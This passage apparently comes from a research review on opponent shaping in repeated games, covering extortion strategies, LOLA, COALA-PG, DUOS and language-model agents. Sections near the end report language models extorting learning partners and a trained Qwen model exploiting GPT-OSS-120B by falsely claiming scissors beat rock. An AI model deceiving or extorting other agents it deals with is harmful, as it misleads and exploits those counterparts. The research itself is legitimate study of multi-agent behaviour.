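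The shapers learned strategies that resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the extortion formula to strategies from 64 training runs and to 64 random strategies, and the formula fitted only the learned strategies well. An exact match was unlikely, because the games were discounted and the shapers also earned payoffs while their partners were still learning.

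This gives a shaper a reason not to demand too much. In the small model, the shaper plays (a, 0) for 20 episodes against a partner that starts at q = 0.5 and takes steps of size 0.25. The shaper averages -1.04 with tit-for-tat (a = 1), -0.87 with a = 0.8 and -0.78 with a = 0.65. Below a = 0.65 its payoff falls, because the partner takes too long to learn to cooperate.

### Two extortioners teach each other to cooperate

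In the second experiment, two shapers first learned to extort naive learners and then trained against each other. Their extortion strategies turned into cooperative ones. The same happened when a shaper trained against a copy of itself.

The small model shows why. If the partner plays (a2, b2) and the agent cooperates at a rate p, the agent's payoff has the same form as the naive partner's did earlier:

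V1 = -2 + 2b2 + [2(a2 - b2) - 1]p

The bracket is the agent's gain from one more unit of its own cooperation. It is -1 against a partner that cooperates unconditionally and +3/7 against the extortioner (5/7, 0). The own-payoff term therefore pushes the agent to cooperate less with the unconditional cooperator and more with the extortioner.

Two extortioners playing (5/7, 0) start stuck in mutual defection. Changing a has no effect at first because there is no cooperation to respond to. Raising b increases an agent's payoff, because when it occasionally cooperates after a defection, the other agent cooperates in return with probability 5/7, and the exchange can continue for several rounds. As cooperation becomes more common, raising a starts to increase the payoff too.

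For two identical agents with equal learning rates, the gradient formulas that Wolfe and Plotkin derive make a and b change in the ratio b to 1 - a. This keeps (1 - a)² + b² constant, so the pair moves along an arc centred on tit-for-tat:

| a | b | a - b | Rounds in which each cooperates | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0% | -2 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 37% | -1.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% | -1.50 |
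| 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 63% | -1.37 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 100% | -1 |

The agents start with an extortion strategy and end at its generous counterpart, (1, 2/7). Neither agent's gradient includes a shaping term during this change. Shaping matters earlier, because it gives both agents strategies that reward cooperation strongly enough for the own-payoff term to make each agent cooperate more.

The slope falls in the middle of the arc, and if it reaches 1/2 the agents stop learning to cooperate. To avoid this, they have to start with a above about 0.65:

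| Starting a | Extortion factor | Average payoff from a naive learner over 20 episodes | Final payoff to each of two such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -1.04 | -1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | -0.87 | -1 |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | -0.78 | -1 |
| 0.6 | 7 | -0.79 | -1.76 |

In this model, the strategy that earns the most from a naive learner is barely moderate enough for two agents using it to reach full cooperation. The limit may not hold exactly in the experiment, where the shapers had full memory-one strategies and stored them as log-odds.

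Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, had already found a similar path in evolving populations. They studied players who each enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs. If that relation makes the payoffs rise and fall together, as extortion does, a large population moves steadily towards full cooperation, because giving in to extortioners yields a higher payoff than extorting them. When Hilbe and colleagues removed all strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

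In a population of two players, however, the same model led to the lowest possible payoffs. Players in that model copy whoever scores higher, so when there are only two, each benefits from scoring more than the other. Shapers instead compare their own payoffs under different strategies, and giving in can raise an agent's payoff even if it raises its partner's more. Whether extortion turns into cooperation therefore depends on agents maximising their own payoff rather than their lead over their partner.

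### Why shapers need naive learners around

The third experiment compared groups made up only of shapers with groups that also contained naive learners. Over 32 runs, the mixed groups learned to cooperate, while the shaper-only groups ended up defecting.

Shapers that train only with each other keep defecting, as naive learners do, because their partners reciprocate too little to make cooperation worthwhile. A shaper could change that by teaching its partner to reciprocate more, but if it can't observe its partner's learning, its gradient leaves out this effect.

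In a mixed group, each shaper follows a weighted average of two gradients. The gradient from naive learners moves it from defection towards extortion, and the gradient from other shapers then moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues started some mixed groups with agents that cooperated only 1% of the time. The shapers soon learned to shape naive learners but took longer to learn to cooperate on the first move, which shaping naive learners gave them no reason to do. After that, they switched fairly abruptly to full cooperation with each other.

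The small model suggests why the pull towards cooperation wins, even though a shaper can always earn more by defecting occasionally against a naive learner that cooperates anyway. Suppose all the shapers play (1, 0.1). If one of them lowers *a* slightly, its partner defects more in response, which makes the first shaper defect more in turn, and so on. For each unit decrease in *a*, its payoff falls by 4.2 against another shaper but rises by at most 1 against a fully cooperative naive learner. Even if three quarters of its partners are naive, the weighted loss of 1.05 is larger than the weighted gain of at most 0.75.

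Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed groups either. Shapers that started with tit-for-tat moved to slightly different strategies that taught naive learners faster, while still cooperating fully with each other. The small model can't reproduce this, because tit-for-tat already has the steepest slope that a reactive strategy can have. The shapers may have improved by also responding to their own last move, which the model leaves out.

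These memory-one shapers use the same five probabilities with every partner. To cooperate fully with a copy of itself, a shaper has to cooperate on the first move and after every round of mutual cooperation. It will then also cooperate fully with a naive learner that always cooperates, so it can't extort that learner. To extort such learners and still cooperate fully with its peers, an agent needs a longer memory to tell the two apart.

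### What a longer look-ahead does to LOLA

LOLA agents learn to cooperate even with no naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is because each LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner, simulating one or more learning steps from the partner's actual strategy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also a shaper. The gradient then combines an incentive to shape with an incentive to cooperate with a partner that cooperates conditionally.

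If this explanation is right, a longer look-ahead should prevent cooperation, because the imagined partner becomes too different from the real one. Meulemans and colleagues tested look-aheads of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 steps in an exact version of LOLA, with 64 runs for each. Pairs cooperated when the look-ahead was short but earned low payoffs when it was long.

The LOLA agents earned little because each was trying to extort the other, not because they had learned to defect unconditionally. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers froze a strategy learned with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, so the frozen strategy was extortion.

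The small model shows how the imagined partner changes. Suppose both agents currently play (5/7, 0), and one of them simulates the other's learning with steps of size 0.1:

| Simulated steps | Imagined partner's strategy | Imagined partner's slope | Agent's gain from one more unit of its own cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0) | 0.71 | +0.43 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.09) | 0.63 | +0.25 |
| 3 | (0.74, 0.21) | 0.52 | +0.04 |
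| 10 | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.40 | -0.20 |
| 20 | (1, 0.74) | 0.26 | -0.47 |

With each step, the imagined partner cooperates more and punishes defection less. After about four steps, the agent's own-payoff term favours taking more, even though the real partner would punish that.

In the earlier small model, unlike here, a larger assumed learning rate η made LOLA fairer. The first-order formula used there calculates the own-payoff term using the partner's actual strategy, so a larger η strengthens only the shaping term. The version that Meulemans and colleagues tested calculates everything after the last simulated step, when the imagined partner is cooperating so much that the agent has little left to teach it.

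To restore the missing reason to cooperate, Meulemans and colleagues mixed LOLA's gradient with the plain gradient of each agent's own payoff, calculated against the partner's actual strategy. Pairs with long look-aheads then did better. The plain gradient got no weight for look-aheads of 1 or 2 steps, 25% for 3 steps, 40% for 10 and 60% for 20. Two naive learners, which follow only the plain gradient, usually end up defecting. Adding it can restore cooperation here because both agents have already learned from the LOLA gradient to reward cooperation.

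### The COALA-PG rule

Exact gradients are available only for simple games, so agents that use neural networks have to estimate their gradients from sampled play. Naive learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and make a single update based on the average, which makes it hard to measure how well a shaper is teaching them.

Suppose the batch contains 16 games. A shaper's move in one of them has its full effect on the rest of that game but changes the naive learner's update by only about a sixteenth. However, the updated learner then plays all 16 games of the next episode, so the small change affects every one of them. COALA-PG accounts for this by crediting each move with

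(rewards in the rest of this game + rewards from all B games in later episodes) / B

where B is the number of games in the batch. The rule adds up the resulting gradients over the batch instead of averaging them, because averaging would make the effect on the partner's learning vanish in large batches. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average. Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG needs no second derivatives and no access to the partner's strategy or learning rule.

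The M-FOS rule, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from the published code, divides only the later rewards by B, so with 16 games it gives the current game 16 times too much weight. An agent trained mainly on the current game's rewards has little incentive to shape how the other agent learns. This did not harm the original M-FOS experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, which used exact payoffs.

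To compare the rules, Meulemans and colleagues trained identical recurrent networks in a prisoner's dilemma with 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The shapers could remember all earlier episodes, while naive learners remembered only the current one. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents first got them to defect less and then exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

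The researchers then trained groups of shapers in which each shaper met a naive learner three quarters of the time, without telling the shapers which kind of partner they had. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, but not when the researchers removed the naive learners. With the M-FOS rule, whole groups ended up defecting even with naive learners present.

M-FOS agents failed to cooperate with each other, but an M-FOS agent did learn to cooperate with a COALA-PG agent, which is a more effective shaper. The two agents in that pairing each earned about -1.15 on the payoff scale used here.

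A shaper with a long memory could in principle extort naive learners and cooperate with its peers. The scores don't quite show that one network did both, because the extortion scores come from agents that trained only against naive learners and the cooperation scores come from agents in mixed groups. The M-FOS results have the same limitation. Weis and colleagues later reproduced the shift from extortion to cooperation with agents that adapt during a single game, without a separate class of naive learners.

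Meulemans and colleagues did not train COALA-PG against LOLA. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it extorts naive learners, because it would repeatedly observe LOLA learning from scratch, while LOLA would never observe COALA-PG learning. M-FOS had the same advantage when it exploited LOLA.

### Cleaning a river

The researchers also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a grid of 20 squares. One column is an orchard and another is a river. Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river and stop growing once there are three patches. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player is better off if the other does it. Players can also "zap" a nearby opponent, which usually freezes it for five time steps.

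Cooperation here means sharing the cleaning and not zapping, which takes many coordinated moves. A naive learner starting from scratch would learn too slowly for a shaper to see the effects of its own behaviour. So in the mixed groups, the naive learners began each series as copies of the current shapers, but could remember only the current episode.

When COALA-PG agents trained against only naive learners, they earned more than agents trained with the older model-free rules. The naive learners learned to zap less and did clearly more of the cleaning than the shapers. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, so the naive learners also earned more than they did with shapers trained by the older rules. The work was still divided unequally, but less so than with those shapers.

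Meulemans and colleagues call this exploitation. It looks more like unequal gain because the naive learners earned more, although we can't tell from a comparison with other shapers whether they would have earned even more if both players had shared the work equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can take more from a cooperative partner only by defecting, and the partner loses more from each defection than the shaper gains. In CleanUp-lite, a shaper can gain by leaving the cleaning to its partner, but both players benefit from the clean river.

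Shapers in mixed groups zapped each other less and less during training, and eventually less than shapers and naive learners had in the first experiment. They also divided the cleaning more fairly than shapers trained with the other rules.

### Cooperation without any shaping

Selfish learners can also reach cooperation without shaping, as Wolfe and Plotkin's population of naive learners did when their learning rates varied.

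The outcome depended on how many agents still had a high a when every agent's b had fallen to almost zero. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the learning rates at that point. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, and one that had learned at identical rates still ended in defection when they switched it to varied rates.

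At that moment every agent is playing roughly (a, 0), so those with a between 1/2 and 1 are extortioners in Press and Dyson's sense. The population then becomes cooperative for the same reason that two shapers do once they have learned to extort, because enough partners reward cooperation that the own-payoff term favours it. Wolfe and Plotkin derive a condition under which every agent's a rises while b stays at its minimum. For a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, the condition is that slightly more than a third play tit-for-tat.

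Slow learners can preserve existing reciprocity but, as Wolfe and Plotkin point out, can't create it, whereas shapers with naive partners can start from pure defection. Varied learning rates also need a population to work in, and results were mixed in groups of only ten. In a large population, small random changes to each update had a similar effect to varied rates, but an isolated pair of learners with the same kind of noise still ended up defecting. Slow learners therefore can't explain why two LOLA agents cooperate.

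The population reaches a forgiving form of tit-for-tat close to (1, 1/2). Because agents occasionally make mistakes, becoming more forgiving benefits them until the slope falls to 1/2. If everyone then becomes slightly more forgiving, the slope drops below the threshold and cooperating no longer benefits an agent. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with identical, moderate learning rates can't recover from such a change. When they disturbed random fractions of the population in random directions, populations with varied rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while populations with identical rates never recovered.

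The two routes also produce agents that treat a new naive learner differently. An agent playing (1, 1/2) gives its partner -1 a round whatever the partner does, so a naive learner has no reason to cooperate. If the learner always defects, the forgiving agent gets -2.5, less than it would get from mutual defection. Shapers that have trained with naive learners have a reason to keep b low, because the shaping term penalises forgiving a partner that is still learning. Cooperating agents may therefore look the same when they play each other, whether or not they are shapers, but behave differently when they play a new naive learner.

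## Sequence models and language models: agents that shape and can be shaped

COALA-PG relies on two separate kinds of agent: shapers that keep their strategy for a series of episodes, and naive learners that update after each one. A single neural network can fill both roles if it adapts during a game. Weis and colleagues trained such networks with ordinary reinforcement learning and no shaping term, and the networks learned to cooperate.

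### Learning without changing weights

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A *sequence model* is a network that reads a series of events, such as the moves in a game so far, and predicts or chooses the next one. Because its choice depends on everything it has read, it can play differently in round 80 than in round 5 even though its weights are the same. This is called *in-context learning*, and a language model does it when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

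An agent that learns in context learns at two speeds. During a game, it works out how its partner plays and moves towards whatever earns the most reward against that partner, much as a naive learner does. Between games, training changes its weights to raise its total reward over a whole game.

The slower process can discover shaping because, if the partner adapts during the game, the agent's early moves change the partner's later ones, which affects the agent's total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore captures what a partner learns within a game but not between games, which is why LOLA needed an extra term.

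### Training with varied partners

Weis and colleagues trained agents that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used (1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection). Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed memory-one strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

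The networks were recurrent and had only 128 hidden units, far fewer than any language model. Weis and colleagues trained some of them with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the rest with *predictive policy improvement* (PPI), a method they devised. A PPI agent learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. It simulates 15 rounds ahead for each move it could make and becomes more likely to choose the move that does better in the simulations. It then retrains on the games it has played.

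Both kinds of agent ended up cooperating with other learners. Partway through training, they began games by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

### From best response to extortion to cooperation

To find out why this happened, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate steps, starting with agents that played only against the random fixed strategies. These agents learned to identify a strategy from its moves and settle on the best response within a single game. Few random strategies make cooperation worthwhile, so an agent playing against them does well to defect unless it finds signs of reciprocity.

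The researchers then froze the weights of one of these agents, which could still adapt during a game, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because the frozen one moved towards whatever response earned it the most reward.

How much the new agent gained depended on the algorithm. With PPI, it earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation, so it got an unequal share without exploiting its partner in the strict sense. With A2C, it did exploit the frozen agent, earning about 1.25 a round, which means the frozen agent can't have averaged more than 0.5. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it had found a complex adversarial strategy that worked on this particular opponent.

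In the last step, two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other. During each game, each agent pushed the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation, as they had when Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortioners together. PPI pairs learned to cooperate. A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting because their training was unstable.

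### Two changes that bring back defection

Weis and colleagues repeated the full experiment with one change at a time. In one version, they told each agent who its partner was. If the partner was a fixed strategy, the agent received that strategy's five probabilities before the first round, and if the partner was another learner, the agent received a row of zeros. The agents ended up defecting against each other.

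The extra information made both players worse off because an agent that knows its partner's strategy has no need to work it out from the moves, so it never learns to adapt during a game. It can also treat other learners as a separate case and apply nothing it learned from the fixed strategies, which leaves two such agents in the same position as two naive learners starting from scratch.

In the other version, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only with another learner. For PPI agents, they also replaced the games used for initial training with random moves. These agents ended in mutual defection too.

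Cooperation in this experiment therefore depends on each agent being open to extortion. An agent that ignores its partner's behaviour can't be extorted, but its partner also has nothing to gain by rewarding it for cooperating. Both agents stay adaptable because they are uncertain about their partners, and this gives each a reason to reciprocate.

The same openness could be a weakness after training ends. When a company releases a model with fixed weights, the model is in the position of the frozen agent, which a newcomer can study indefinitely. Weis and colleagues tested this on an agent that had played only against fixed strategies, but not on agents that had finished learning to cooperate, which may be harder to extort.

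Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to large models, which already learn in context and train on varied behaviour. Extending it would require language models to adapt to a partner in roughly the way these small networks do.

### Language models facing an extortioner

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five open language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without training them on the game. Each model played 30-round games against the four types of program that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students, two extortionate and two generous. A patient naive learner would learn to cooperate with all four.

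Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortioners. The gap was 33 points for a small DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo. Against extortioners, most of the reasoning models' games ended close to mutual defection, so the extortioners gained little.

Jung and colleagues found that the models often worked out the payoffs for a single round, in which defecting is always better, so they were not necessarily punishing unfairness. When Qwen3-8B was reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, its gap widened to 80 points. The model cooperated more steadily with generous programs, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed.

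The other two models, which didn't reason before answering, hardly adapted. Llama's cooperation rate was 28 percentage points higher after its partner had taken advantage of it than after mutual cooperation. A partner can easily exploit such a model just by defecting, without having to teach it to cooperate.

Planning further ahead could make a model easier to extort. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which reasoning models eventually play close to a best response to their partner, without any change to their weights. The models must plan over future rounds; responding only to the partner's predicted next move is not enough. A model that met these conditions would end up cooperating fully with a fixed extortioner.

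### ShapeLLM: one language model trains another

A language model can also shape a partner whose weights are changing. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS and Shaper to language models to create ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single letter.

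The pair played trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The naive learner's prompt gave the payoffs and the result of the last round, and the learner updated its weights after every episode. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the trial began, which let it detect changes in its partner. The shaper updated its weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes.

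These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | -0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. It is a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Solving the payoff formulas shows that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The shaper earned more than 3.67, the most an extortioner can earn here. The learner scored 0.10 and could have scored at least 1 by always defecting.

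The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. After holding steady for a while, it slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. Khan and colleagues' Shaper left its partner in a similar state. In both cases, the learner may have kept cooperating because it seldom tried defecting.

In Chicken, pairs of naive learners always settled on one driver going straight and the other swerving, but which driver went straight varied between runs. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and got the better payoff nearly every time. In matching pennies, it won almost every round, although an opponent that tossed a coin would have broken even. For this game, Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate the learners settled into fixed patterns. The slower rate may have made them easier to exploit.

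When a naive learner received a running count for the current episode, both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the count alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. Shaping also worked when learners started with different tendencies to cooperate and when the researchers reworded the prompt. However, presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's score to 3.50 and raised its partner's to 0.53. The shaper's scores all come from games against the learner it had trained with, so they don't show how it would perform against a new learner.

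The last two games test whether shaping can help the partner. In a stag hunt, players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but gives a smaller reward. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, while pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, because the same outcome was best for both.

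Garcia Segura and colleagues created the cooperative prisoner's dilemma by changing only the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation, which they raised from 3 to 6. The learner then earned 2.86 instead of 0.10. The shaper was just as able to influence its partner in both games, but in the cooperative version it gained most by cooperating. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because its best policy was then to cooperate even if its partner defected.

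Garcia Segura and colleagues' results show that language models can exploit naive learners. They never paired two shapers, so their results leave open whether two such models would cooperate.

### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity in language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Dereck Piche and colleagues, pairs shapers with each other. The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning in three ten-round games. All the models became greedy, including those that had cooperated fairly often at first.

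They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method that earlier researchers had developed for small networks. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit = agent's advantage + βγ × partner's advantage × discounted sum of the agent's past advantages

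The number β sets the strength of the shaping term, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of -1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. With the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, βγ is 0.45. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the credit for cooperating is -1 + 2.7 = 1.7. If they add up to -2, it is -1 - 2.7 = -3.7. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when the game has gone well for it and to hurt its partner when it has gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. Unlike LOLA's shaping term, this one contains no second derivatives, so it is practical for large networks. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the trained agent doesn't need them.

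The agents trained against current and earlier versions of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to cooperate with each other and to defect against a partner that always defected, losing only the first round. They also cooperated with partners that always cooperated, although they could have earned more by defecting, possibly because none of their training partners were built to let defection go unpunished.

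The other two games involve dividing items that the players value differently, so both do best over time if each item goes to the player who values it more. In Split No-Comm the players know each other's values and can't talk. In Trust-and-Split, each player's value is private and they exchange messages before making their proposals. These are the average payoffs, with the first player's score first:

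| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

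Advantage Alignment agents did much better against a greedy partner than cooperators did, and lost to it only slightly. They treated cooperators less fairly than in the prisoner's dilemma. In Split No-Comm they exploited cooperators, earning more than each agent would if two cooperators played together, while their partner earned less. In Trust-and-Split they earned more than their cooperating partner, but less than they would have from full cooperation.

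Part of this inequality comes from failed training, since two of the eight runs in each game ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored exactly as greedy agents do against cooperators, the agents in the six successful runs took somewhat more than their share in Split No-Comm, averaging about 131 against 114, and shared about equally in Trust-and-Split, averaging about 43 against 44.

Every run without the shaping term ended in greedy behavior. The same settings also failed to transfer to Olmo3, a different 7-billion-parameter model. All three of its training runs broke down, and the model began to produce malformed answers.

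### Larger models

None of these experiments shows a large language model shaping a partner that is still updating its weights. The models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, each game had two players and at most 20 rounds, and the rules specified the exact payoff for each outcome. Language models can learn both extortion and reciprocity under these conditions, but we can't infer from this how often either would arise between commercial systems with many partners and less clearly defined goals.

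Larger models do have one of the ingredients, reciprocity. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. But *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports that larger models and more reasoning effort did not steadily improve payoffs against an opponent that models how another agent learns.

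Training on a specific task can matter more than model size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle as a buyer against a fixed seller. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Early in training, its opening offers fell so low that the seller often walked away, as a partner may refuse an extortioner that demands too much. The model then raised its offers, became more persuasive, and lowered its offers again while still closing about 90% of possible deals.

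The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it wasn't trained against, it still earned 0.41, while a GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.18. The seller's weights never changed, so this is skilled bargaining, not opponent shaping. But the buyer's advantage carried over to a stronger opponent, and the ShapeLLM experiments didn't test for that kind of transfer.

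Piche and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they ran at low reasoning effort. They froze its weights and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the much smaller Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split, where a hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values the coins more. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that Qwen should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result.

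When the researchers instead froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. The comparison favours the frozen agent because it had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model that punished greed held up against the kind of training that had beaten the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

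## Shapers with cooperation among peers written into their training

The COALA-PG agents and the sequence models maximised only their own payoffs. They learned to cooperate with each other because each had first learned to extort, which gave the other a reason to cooperate. Some researchers build in that reason by rewarding agents during training for a partner's payoff or for returning favours. Two such agents cooperate about as fully as two LOLA or M-FOS agents do, so one cannot tell from a high self-play score how the cooperation came about.

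### DUOS: an update rule found by training

A LOLA agent follows an update formula that people derived. In DUOS, short for Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to do the job of the formula. The agent has an ordinary memory-one strategy, which starts out random. It plays a series of 20-round matches against one partner, and after each match the rule changes the strategy in three steps:

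1. For each of the five situations (the opening move and the four possible outcomes of the last round), the rule reads how often the situation came up, how often the partner cooperated in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and what the agent earned on average.
2. It combines these numbers with the agent's own payoff table and a memory of earlier matches.
3. It raises or lowers the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation.

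Unlike M-FOS, the rule never sees the partner's strategy. It doesn't see the partner's payoffs or way of learning either.

To train the rule, Lee and colleagues ran series of 100 matches and added random noise to the changes. They reinforced changes that led to higher payoffs than in other runs from the same starting point. The partners came in fixed proportions, and the credit depended on the partner:

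| Partner | Share of training | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 40% | Average of both payoffs |
| Naive learner | 40% | Its own payoff |
| Unconditional cooperator | 10% | Its own payoff |
| Unconditional defector | 10% | Its own payoff |

Crediting each agent with the average payoff changes the game that two copies play. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that counts only its own payoff does better in a single round by defecting, whatever its partner does. But the average payoff is 1 if both defect, 2.5 if one does and 3 if neither does. An agent credited with the average therefore does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does, even in a single round, where tit-for-tat is impossible.

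The agent has no such reason to cooperate with the other partners. It earns most by defecting against both unconditional partners and steering the naive learner. Training therefore favours a rule that distinguishes a copy from other partners by how they play.

### DUOS with naive learners, copies and other shapers

These are the average payoffs per round over 50 matches:

| Partner | DUOS | Partner's payoff |
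|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| COALA-PG | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS exploited the naive learner slightly more than M-FOS did in the same tournament, scoring 3.88 to the learner's 1.08. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the last match, the learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. DUOS was earning 4.39 a round, and the cooperation rates imply that the learner was earning only about 0.6, though it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. This learner took larger learning steps than any learner DUOS had faced in training.

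To check that DUOS had taught the learner to cooperate, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14% of rounds, and DUOS averaged 1.42 instead of 3.96. DUOS has to keep changing its strategy to get the higher average, unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner, which can hold a single strategy indefinitely.

When two DUOS agents played each other, both cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and in 99.8% towards the end. Agents from different training runs cooperated about as well. DUOS agents use the same rule to exploit naive learners and to cooperate with their peers. The M-FOS and COALA-PG experiments had left open whether one trained network could do both.

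DUOS cooperated much less with other shapers. It had the highest average score in the tournament, 2.18, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. The low scores are partly due to the partners, since M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG had trained only against naive learners. M-FOS did better against DUOS (2.00) than against LOLA (1.66) or Shaper (1.42). Still, playing copies of itself in training did not bring DUOS close to full cooperation with most other methods.

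After the basic training, Lee and colleagues added six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round they trained a new network, which could see DUOS's exact strategy, to earn as much as possible from the current rule. They then trained the rule further against a mix of copies, naive learners, exploiters and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, this cut what an exploiter could gain from 0.376 to 0.144 a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the drop from 0.106 to 0.078 was small and could have been chance, and the tournament score barely changed. Training against exploiters therefore probably contributed little to DUOS's results in the prisoner's dilemma.

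The rule that DUOS learned in the prisoner's dilemma also worked in two games it was not trained on. In Chicken, where both players get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash, two DUOS agents averaged 2.92 each. Against a naive learner, DUOS got 3.51 and the learner got 1.74. M-FOS and Shaper went straight, and DUOS did not yield to them, so those pairs mostly crashed and got 0.3 or less. A rule trained on Chicken did yield to M-FOS and got 0.98 against it, compared with 0.11 for the rule from the prisoner's dilemma.

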